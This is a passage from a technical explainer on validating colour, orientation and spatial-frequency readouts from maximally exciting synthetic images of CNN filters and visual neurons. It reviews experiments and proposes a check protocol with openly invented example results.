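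Geirhos and colleagues write that it would be fine for a synthetic image to have different low-level features from photographs, as long as the middle and later layers responded similarly. This is sensible for finding out that a unit detects cats, but not for measuring colour or spatial-frequency tuning, because colour and spatial frequency are themselves low-level features. A preferred frequency measured from the MES of a "cat" unit may have little to do with the frequencies in cat photographs.

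The result is harder to apply to early filters because Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has only one convolutional layer before it, so a synthetic image can excite it through fewer alternative paths. Their scale is also less informative in layers where two photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than two of different classes. They left out the few layers where this difference in similarity was below 0.01.

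### What the proofs rule out

The same researchers proved that a unit's most and least effective images don't determine its other responses. Their proof also covers the easier task of predicting only whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For neural networks in general, knowing these images doesn't guarantee a correct prediction even on this task. That remains true if the response is also known never to fall as pixel values rise, or if the function is known to be convex (curved upwards everywhere).

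A limited guarantee is possible if we know that the response can't change too quickly. Let L be the largest possible change in response per unit of distance between images. Then for any image x,

h(x) ≥ h(x*) − L × ‖x − x*‖

where x* is the MES. For instance, if the peak response is 10 and L is 2, every image within a distance of 2.5 from the MES must produce a response of at least 5. This says something about small variations on the MES, but a typical photograph is likely to be much farther away.

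People's success in the first prediction task is consistent with the proofs, because the proofs describe the worst case and training may produce mostly predictable units. The participants' task was also easier than the one the proofs address, since they only had to tell apart two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's responses.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

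### Synthetic images shown to real neurons

The best evidence in favour of synthetic images comes from a neuroscience experiment that Walker, Sinz and several colleagues described in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). On the first day they showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses and used it to generate an MES for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days they showed the mice these images and several kinds of control image while recording from the same neurons.

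| Control image | Neurons that responded more to the MES | Significantly more to the MES | Significantly more to the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match the MES | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Best photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The MES drove most neurons more strongly than the controls did, but not by the tenfold margin seen in InceptionV1. The best of 5,000 cropped photographs often looked very similar to the MES. But only 1.6% of the crops produced more than half of the response to the MES in the fitted network, and 0.04%, or two in 5,000, produced more than three quarters. The response to the MES was therefore close to the upper end of the neurons' normal range, though few photographs produced a response near it. Artificial units may differ because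 a ReLU's output has no upper limit, unlike a neuron's firing rate.

The experiment also gives a reason not to treat the MES as a summary of how a neuron usually responds. When Walker and Sinz used each MES as a linear filter, it predicted the neuron's responses less well than the linear model's filter did, even though the MES excited the neuron more. The linear filters also lacked the fine detail of the MESs, so the two images could give different preferred frequencies for the same neuron.

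Neuroscientists have since generated MESs for more than 1,200 neurons in area V4 of two monkeys. For 55 of these neurons, all in one monkey, they compared the response to the neuron's own MES with its responses to seven strongly exciting photograph crops of the same size, position and contrast. On average, the MES produced the stronger response. The fitted network predicted responses to the combined set of MESs and crops as well as it predicted responses to whole photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 in both cases. This is good evidence that its predictions did not fail on synthetic images. However, the training photographs were all grey, so the study provides no evidence about colour.

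These experiments test the fitted network as well as the image. An MES excites a neuron only if the network models that neuron well enough and the optimiser finds a good enough image, so a failure could come from either. Both teams selected neurons whose responses the network predicted well, so the results may not apply to neurons it predicts less well.

A researcher can feed an artificial unit's MES into the original network and measure the exact response, without needing a fitted network. The response will be high because the optimiser maximised it, so the equivalent of the neuroscience test is almost impossible to fail. Passing it doesn't show that the MES describes how the unit responds to photographs.

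Even if an image passes a test on a neuron, a different network fitted to the same recordings might produce another image that works equally well. The mouse MESs were similar across random starts and recording days, but this doesn't show that a different kind of network would produce similar ones. The earlier work by Bashiri and colleagues is more reassuring, because a second network with a different architecture responded strongly to the images learned from the first.

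### From recognising features to measuring them

None of the human experiments asked participants to estimate a filter's preferred orientation or spatial frequency, so participants' accuracy doesn't measure how accurately those properties can be read from an MES. A program can measure the spacing of stripes in an image that looks meaningless to a person, and a participant might choose the correct photograph because it is red, even if the MES has the wrong spatial frequency.

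Filter 189 in InceptionV1's fourth convolutional layer, used in the first experiment, comes close to a direct test. It seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The example photographs showed this clearly, but the synthetic images were surprisingly unclear, although seven of ten participants still answered correctly with them, compared with eight with photographs. Those synthetic images would probably have given a poor measure of the filter's orientation tuning. Borowski and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the settings, including a term that makes the nine images differ from each other. A single MES made with other settings might have been clearer.

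The experiments also leave out the filters for which reading off colour, orientation and spatial frequency makes the most sense. Borowski and colleagues began at the fourth convolutional layer of InceptionV1. The 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues left out AlexNet and the first layer of each network it tested. Poor results for object-like features in later layers are therefore only weak evidence against measuring stripes in AlexNet's second layer. The test with neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex is more relevant, but it measured how strongly the neurons responded, not whether a readout was correct.

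A synthetic image can correctly show the frequency a filter is most sensitive to even when another frequency has more influence on the filter's responses to photographs. The linear filter in the earlier frequency table has its largest amplitude at 3 cycles, and its MES under the L2 constraint shows this. In photographs, each frequency contributes to the variation in the filter's response in proportion to the filter's squared amplitude times the natural power at that frequency. If each row of the table stands for one grating, 2 cycles contributes 42% of the variation, 3 cycles 29% and 1 cycle 23%.

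The difference can be larger for colour. The filter with weights of 1.0 for red, 0.2 for green and −0.1 for blue has a reddish-orange MES. But if the three colour channels have equal variances and correlations of 0.9, as in the earlier example, about 95% of the variation in its response to uniform patches comes from brightness.

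## How can a colour, orientation or frequency readout be checked?

It is safest to start with the first layer, where a researcher can calculate the correct answer from the weights. The researcher generates an MES for each first-layer filter with the settings planned for the deeper layers, crops it to the receptive field, and applies the same formulas to the image and to the weights. If the results differ, there is no reason to trust measurements from the MES in deeper layers, where the correct answer is unknown.

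### Filters with a known answer

The first-layer measurements Tamura published in 2025 are examples of such target values. The network had 64 first-layer filters, arranged in 32 streams of two. The table gives the values for two of these pairs.

| Filter | Orientation index | Preferred orientation | Colour index | Preferred hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, first | 0.842 | 1.24° | 0.0030 | Not measured |
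| Striped, second | 0.853 | 1.69° | 0.0028 | Not measured |
| Magenta, first | 0.038 | Not measured | 0.990 | 331.7° |
| Magenta, second | 0.216 | Not measured | 0.992 | 317.3° |

These targets apply only to Tamura's own trained network, so anyone using a different network has to calculate new ones. Tamura didn't measure a preferred orientation for the unoriented magenta filters, and the comparison with MESs should leave out unoriented filters too. Orientation differences also have to wrap around at 180 degrees, so that 179 and 1 degrees count as 2 degrees apart.

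The colour index is very sensitive to noise. Suppose the MES of the first striped filter contains leftover noise that is independent in each colour channel and has a tenth of the pattern's power. The image still closely matches the filter, with a cosine of 0.95 between its pixels and the weights, but its colour index is about 0.048, which is 16 times the target.

The magenta filters can show which constraint the optimiser really applied. Their hues imply that the blue weight lies 47% of the way from the green weight to the red weight in the first filter and 71% of the way in the second. If the green weight is the negative of the red one, the blue weight is slightly negative in the first and positive in the second. Under the L2 constraint, the MESs reproduce both hues. Under a pixel bound, or if Adam acts like one, the first MES is red (0 degrees) and the second is magenta (300 degrees), so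 the 14-degree difference between the filters' hues becomes 60 degrees between their MESs.

Matching indices don't prove that the image matches the filter, because they ignore phase. The two striped filters are 154 degrees out of phase, and when Tamura fed both of them 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, their responses had a correlation of −0.62. An MES with the wrong phase would therefore pass every test in the table, but the cosine between the image and the weights would reveal the error.

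A single-unit test in the first layer checks the optimiser, the constraint and the formulas, but not the effects of ReLUs or pooling, because none lie between the image and the filter. Repeating the test with the filter-mean objective shows how much averaging over the map changes each readout. In the earlier example with AlexNet's stride, averaging could change the preferred frequency from 41 to 56 cycles per image.

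### Planted filters and untrained networks

To check a readout in deeper layers, a researcher can plant a filter with known tuning by overwriting some of the network's weights. For example, the researcher can replace four first-layer filters with striped patches that share an orientation and a frequency but have phases a quarter of a cycle apart. The researcher then sets a second-layer filter's weights to 1 for each of these four filters at the central position and 0 everywhere else. The second-layer filter's MES should have the same orientation and frequency as the patches, but may have any phase.

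Another useful test is to plant a filter that the method should fail on, such as one that adds responses to vertical and horizontal stripes. The checks should flag this filter rather than accept a single preferred orientation. Planted filters are simpler than trained ones, so recovering them is only a minimum requirement.

A network with the same architecture but random weights shows which readouts appear without training. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare measured the hues that most excited and most inhibited the filters of small networks before and after training. Before training, these hues clustered at the colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 255, such as pure red, yellow and cyan.

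Between neighbouring primary and secondary colours, such as red and yellow, a fully saturated hue sweep changes only one channel, so a linear filter's response is highest at one of those two colours. The filter with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 gives 1.0 for pure red, 1.05 for the orange at 16 degrees and 1.2 for yellow. The sweep therefore gives a preferred hue of 60 degrees, while the MES under the L2 constraint correctly gives 16. To make the two comparable, the sweep should use colours that are equally far from mid-grey and have the same total of red, green and blue, which moves its peak to 16 degrees.

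The untrained copy can also be used to check spatial frequency, because it has the same strides and pooling as the trained network. If the MESs of its deeper layers also had a median frequency of 14 to 15 cycles per image, the similar values in Tamura's colourless stream would come from the architecture. A large difference between the two networks would make that explanation less likely, though training could also change how strongly the pooling pattern appears in the MESs.

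### Tuning curves from gratings

Gratings test a filter without an optimiser. Harris and colleagues showed each filter high-contrast grey gratings at a range of orientations, frequencies and phases. They found the combinations of frequency and phase that produced the largest and smallest responses, and plotted the response against orientation for each. For colour, they showed uniform patches of every whole-number hue.

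The baseline for every response was the filter's response to a black image. A filter is *spatially opponent* if some gratings push its response above the baseline and others push it below. It is *colour opponent* if different hues do the same. The most inhibitory hue was identified from the response before the ReLU, because many hues may give a response of zero after it.

Four filters in one network show why this is worth doing. Harris and colleagues also made a picture of each filter from the gradient of one unit's response at a nearly blank image, much like the first step of an optimiser. The hue curves showed that three of the filters were colour opponent, although their pictures looked like grey edge detectors. The fourth picture looked like a coloured spot with a contrasting surround, but every grating raised that filter's response above the baseline, and its strongest response to colour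 was to blue, at about 240 degrees.

Mid-grey is a better baseline than black for checking an MES because it has the same average brightness as the gratings. If black is zero and all other pixel values are positive, a filter with mostly positive weights responds more to plain grey than to black. Against a black baseline, every grating may then count as exciting, even if half of them produce a lower response than grey does.

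*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* gives a grid that suits images 224 pixels wide. Jang and Tong used frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image in steps of 4.48, orientations from 0 to 168 degrees in steps of 12, and phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which makes 1,500 gratings. For each filter they took these steps:

1. They averaged the responses over all orientations, phases and positions, which left one value per frequency.
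2. They took the frequency with the largest value as the preferred frequency.
3. They fitted a bell curve to the values on a logarithmic frequency scale, measured its width at half its height, and divided this by the preferred frequency to get the bandwidth.

Averaging over phase works only after a nonlinear step, because a linear unit's responses to the four phases cancel and leave a flat curve.

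Jang and Tong's networks would also be a good test of the MES itself. They trained eight architectures, including AlexNet, on clear photographs alone or on a mixture of clear and blurred ones. When tested with gratings, the networks trained on strongly blurred images preferred the lowest frequencies, and those trained on clear images preferred much higher ones. The trained weights are public. If MESs from the same networks didn't show this difference, their frequency readouts would be hard to defend.

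The grid can't check all of Tamura's frequencies, though. The MESs in the colourful stream had medians of 2 to 4 cycles per image, below the grid's lowest frequency, and grey gratings might not excite those filters at all. The 14 to 15 cycles in the other stream fall between two grid frequencies, 13.44 and 17.92, so the grid would need finer steps to distinguish them from a pooling pattern at 14.

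Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, used a denser grid of 2,048 gratings on networks that predict activity in the mouse primary visual cortex. The grid combined 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight frequencies from 0.01 to 0.32 cycles per pixel. They measured 108 output units in each of eight kinds of image encoder. They took each unit's frequency curve at its preferred orientation rather than averaging over orientations, so gratings that the unit doesn't respond to didn't dilute the curve.

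Each frequency in this grid is about 1.6 times the previous one, so the frequency with the highest response is only a rough estimate of the filter's preference. Lima and colleagues fitted a difference between two bell curves, starting the fit from five different points, and took the fitted curve's peak as the preferred frequency. They accepted a fit only if it explained at least 10% of the variation. They intended this loose criterion only for descriptive summaries, and checking one filter's readout requires a much better fit.

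They also subtracted the smallest response from each orientation curve before calculating the selectivity, L, and this can change L greatly. For example, if a unit's responses at six orientations are 110, 106, 103, 102, 103 and 106, L is 0.02 without the subtraction and 0.61 with it. Because the same curve can give such different values, a grating index and an MES index are comparable only in how they rank filters, unless the unit is linear.

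Any check is worth repeating on more than one fitted model of a neuron, because models that fit the same recordings about equally well can represent orientation differently. In the same study, two encoders predicted the recorded neurons with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but a simple classifier identified a grating's orientation from the first encoder's output 78% of the time and from the second's only 61% of the time.

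### Comparing the grating peak with the MES

The gratings and the MES must be tested on the same unit and have the same L2 norm inside its receptive field. The responses must also be measured at the same point, either before or after the ReLU. Angles must follow the same convention. Image row numbers usually increase downwards, so a program that treats them as increasing upwards will report 30 degrees as 150. The first-layer test will reveal this error if it affects every filter in the same way.

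A readout can be checked by dividing the filter's response to a grating with the MES's orientation and frequency by its response to the best grating. This ratio is easier to interpret than the difference between the two peaks alone. Suppose the MES gives 41 cycles per image and the gratings peak at 31. If the grating at 41 cycles produces 95% of the peak response, the filter barely distinguishes the two frequencies and the readout is acceptable. If it produces 20%, either the readout is wrong or the filter responds to something in the MES that a plain grating lacks.

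Dividing the filter's response to the best grating by its response to the MES helps to separate these explanations. A ratio near 1 means that stripes alone excite the filter almost as strongly as the MES does. A low ratio means that the grating curve describes only a weak part of the filter's behaviour, so disagreement with the MES is less surprising.

### When simple patterns are too weak

Simple patterns become less useful in deeper layers. Fu tested how well bars can locate the receptive fields of units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, using a set of 33,984 black and white bars of various lengths, widths, orientations and positions, and a coloured set four times as large. For each unit, Fu added up the bars that excited it, weighted by its responses, to make a map. Fu then compared this map with one from guided backpropagation, which traces the pixels that raised the unit's response in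 the 100 photograph patches that excited it most.

In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the two maps had a correlation of 0.81. Agreement fell in deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG16, while ResNet18 showed no steady trend. To check the reference maps, Fu covered small parts of the photographs and measured how much the response changed. The resulting maps were almost the same as the reference maps, so the bars were more likely the source of the disagreement.

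No AlexNet unit responded more strongly to its best bar than to its best photograph. For most units, the best black and white bar produced less than half the average response to the ten best photograph patches. Contrast may explain part of this gap, because the bars' pixel values stopped at ±1, while the photographs had a standard deviation of about 1 and so could exceed that range. Giving the bars and photographs equal L2 norms would remove that difference.

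Fu mapped position and size, so the results don't show that grating curves give the wrong orientation or frequency in deep layers. But they are a reason to compare the best grating with the best photographs before relying on the grating's curve. Fu also describes a gradient-ascent method that starts from a unit's ten best photograph patches and subtracts the originals at the end, leaving only what the optimiser added. However, the thesis compares the bars with guided backpropagation, not with these optimised images, so it doesn't establish whether bars and MESs agree.

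Colour explained some of the failures. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its receptive field, but the black and white bars placed it on the right, while magenta bars located it correctly. On average, though, coloured bars did not stop the decline with depth.

Fu devised the *colour rotation index* to measure colour sensitivity without bars. It uses 1,000 random photographs, each shown in all six assignments of its red, green and blue values to the three channels. For each photograph, Fu took the standard deviation of the unit's six responses. The index is the average of these standard deviations divided by the standard deviation of the responses to the 1,000 original photographs. Units with a high index tended to respond more to coloured bars than to black and white ones, but the index did not predict how well black and white bars could map a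 unit.

The colour rotation index shows how much colour affects a filter's response to photographs, which can differ from how colourful its MES is. If the colour channels of photographs follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variances and correlations of 0.9, the filter with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 has an index of only about 0.21, because most of the variation in its response comes from brightness. Subtracting the average weight from each weight makes the filter ignore brightness and raises the index to about 0.89, without changing the hue of its MES.

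### Evidence from photographs

The photographs that excite a unit most give another estimate of its preferred colour. Rafegas and colleagues averaged up to 100 patches that produced at least 70% of a unit's maximum response, giving more weight to those with stronger responses. The average was blurred when the patches varied a lot, so a blurred average suggests that no single image describes the unit well.

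The averaged patch is a better check on hue than on frequency. When patches are averaged, small differences in position cancel fine stripes but leave broad areas of colour, and natural images contain more power at low frequencies. So an average with a lower frequency than the MES is no reason to reject the MES, but a clearly green average for a unit with a red MES would be much more worrying.

Rafegas and Vanrell also proposed a colour selectivity index that uses the responses directly. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, describe the calculation:

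colour selectivity index = 1 − (total response to greyscale versions) / (total response to colour versions)

If a unit's three best patches produce responses of 10, 9 and 8 in colour and 4, 5 and 0 in greyscale, the index is 1 − 9/27, or 0.67. In the last block of the networks that Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues studied, the best patches for units with a high index had a narrow range of hues, while those for units with a low index had many hues. The index also varied little between units of the same filter, so one central unit could represent the whole map.

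Converting a patch to greyscale can create apparent colour selectivity. The usual formula gives blue a weight of only about 0.11, so a pure blue patch becomes very dark. A filter that averages the three channels would respond with 0.33 to the blue patch and 0.11 to its grey version, and so appear selective for blue. Replacing each pixel's three values with their average avoids this error.

A greyscale test compares only full colour with none. A fuller test varies hue separately from chroma, the strength of the colour. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) summarises Flachot's research with Karl Gegenfurtner, which found that networks trained to recognise objects were more sensitive to changes in hue than in saturation, a measure closely related to chroma. If this holds for a particular filter, measuring its response across hues will test its preferred colour more sharply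 than gradually fading the image to grey.

### Taking the colour or the stripes out of the MES

The most direct way to check a readout is to remove the property from the MES and measure the response again. For colour, this means replacing each pixel's three channel values with their average, then restoring the original L2 norm before measuring. If colour matters, the response should fall.

This test avoids the sudden jumps in Tamura's colour index. The stripes with red, green and blue gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 have an index of 0, but changing the blue gain to −0.01 raises it to 1. For a linear filter with these weights, the greyscale image produces 78% of the original response in the first case and 77% in the second, which correctly indicates the same moderate dependence on colour in both.

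The greyscale test can also show whether a colour index reflects a colour preference or just noise. If a grey pattern has independent noise in each channel, averaging the channels keeps the pattern but removes two-thirds of the noise power. Restoring the L2 norm then makes the pattern stronger, so the response rises. Tamura's colourless stream had median colour indices of 0.14 to 0.19 in its deeper layers. If noise produced those values and the filters respond roughly linearly, the greyscale versions should raise the response by about 11 to 16%, whereas the response should fall if the filters prefer colour.

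To check a spatial-frequency readout, the researcher removes one band at a time from the image's Fourier transform. The table shows this test for the earlier filter, whose amplitude peaks at 3 cycles, and compares its MESs under the L2 and natural-image constraints. In this test, the remaining image keeps its original contrast.

| Band removed (cycles per filter) | Response lost, L2 constraint | Response lost, natural-image constraint |
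|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 47% | 29% |
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | Less than 1% |

Under the L2 constraint, the largest loss is at 3 cycles, which matches the readout. Under the natural-image constraint, the readout is 1 cycle but the largest loss is at 2 cycles, so the test reveals a problem. Dividing each absolute loss by the amplitude removed recovers the filter's own amplitudes, which peak at 3 cycles under both constraints.

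A deep filter's losses don't have to add up to 100%, because removing one band can switch ReLUs on or off. The response may even rise if the band contained noise or a suppressing pattern. The opposite test, keeping only the chosen band, is therefore useful too. If the response remains, that band is enough to drive the filter. Both tests also work for orientation, with a wedge of the spectrum instead of a ring. The edges of the removed region should fade gradually, because a sharp cut adds ripples to the image.

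### Combining different kinds of evidence

The Circuits researchers combined several of these approaches in their 2020 work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. They examined optimised images and photographs that excited the filters, then measured the filters' responses to artificial curves drawn at different orientations. When they rotated a curve, one filter's response faded as another's grew. They also inspected the weights that built each detector from earlier filters. The photographs and drawn curves aren't affected by the optimiser's faults, and the evidence from the weights doesn't depend on the choice of test images.

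The checks need testing too. In 2025, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues proposed sanity checks for the scores that researchers use to judge verbal explanations of neurons. They drastically changed a concept's labels and found that many common scores hardly moved. MES readouts can be tested in a similar way. Rotating an MES by 30 degrees should change its measured orientation by 30 degrees, and shrinking its pattern to half the size should double its measured frequency. If randomly exchanging readouts between filters doesn't lower their agreement with the gratings, that agreement is not evidence for the readouts.

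### A protocol for one filter

Suppose a single-unit MES for a second-layer AlexNet filter, cropped to 51 pixels, has an orientation of 60 degrees, a frequency of 26 cycles per image and a colour index of 0.15. The table lists the checks in order, with invented results.

| Check | Result for this filter | What a disagreement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First-layer MESs against weights | Cosines above 0.98 and matching indices | The optimiser, constraint or formula is wrong, so fix it before going on |
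| 2. Planted filters | Orientation and frequency recovered | ReLUs or pooling distort the readout even for a simple filter |
| 3. Untrained copy | Median frequency also 26 | A very different median would make an architectural artefact less likely |
| 4. Five restarts | Orientation 58 to 62 degrees, frequency always 26 | The filter has several good patterns, or the optimiser stops too early |
| 5. Gratings | Peak at 60 degrees and 22 cycles, with 95% of that response at 27 | A low response near 26 cycles would point to an artefact or a pattern more complex than stripes |
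| 6. Best grating against best photographs, at equal norm | Grating response 80% as strong | Below about half, the grating curve is weak evidence |
| 7. Removing 22 to 31 cycles | Response falls by 70% | A small fall would mean that the measured stripes contribute little |
| 8. Greyscale MES | Response rises by 12% | A fall would mean that the filter uses colour |
| 9. Greyscale photographs | Colour selectivity index of 0.03 | A high index would suggest a second, coloured pattern that the MES missed |

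The third result shows the need for caution, because AlexNet's pooling can produce a pattern at 28 cycles per image. A 51-pixel crop measures frequency in steps of 4.4 cycles, so a pattern at 28 would also be measured as 26. Restarting the optimiser can't rule out pooling as the cause, since every run has the same pooling. Gratings can rule it out because they don't come from an optimiser, and the filter responds strongly to them at nearly the same frequency.

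The researcher can therefore report an orientation of about 60 degrees and a preferred frequency of 22 to 27 cycles per image, and take the tuning widths from the grating curves. The colour index of 0.15 should not count as evidence of colour selectivity, because the filter responded more strongly after the colour was removed.
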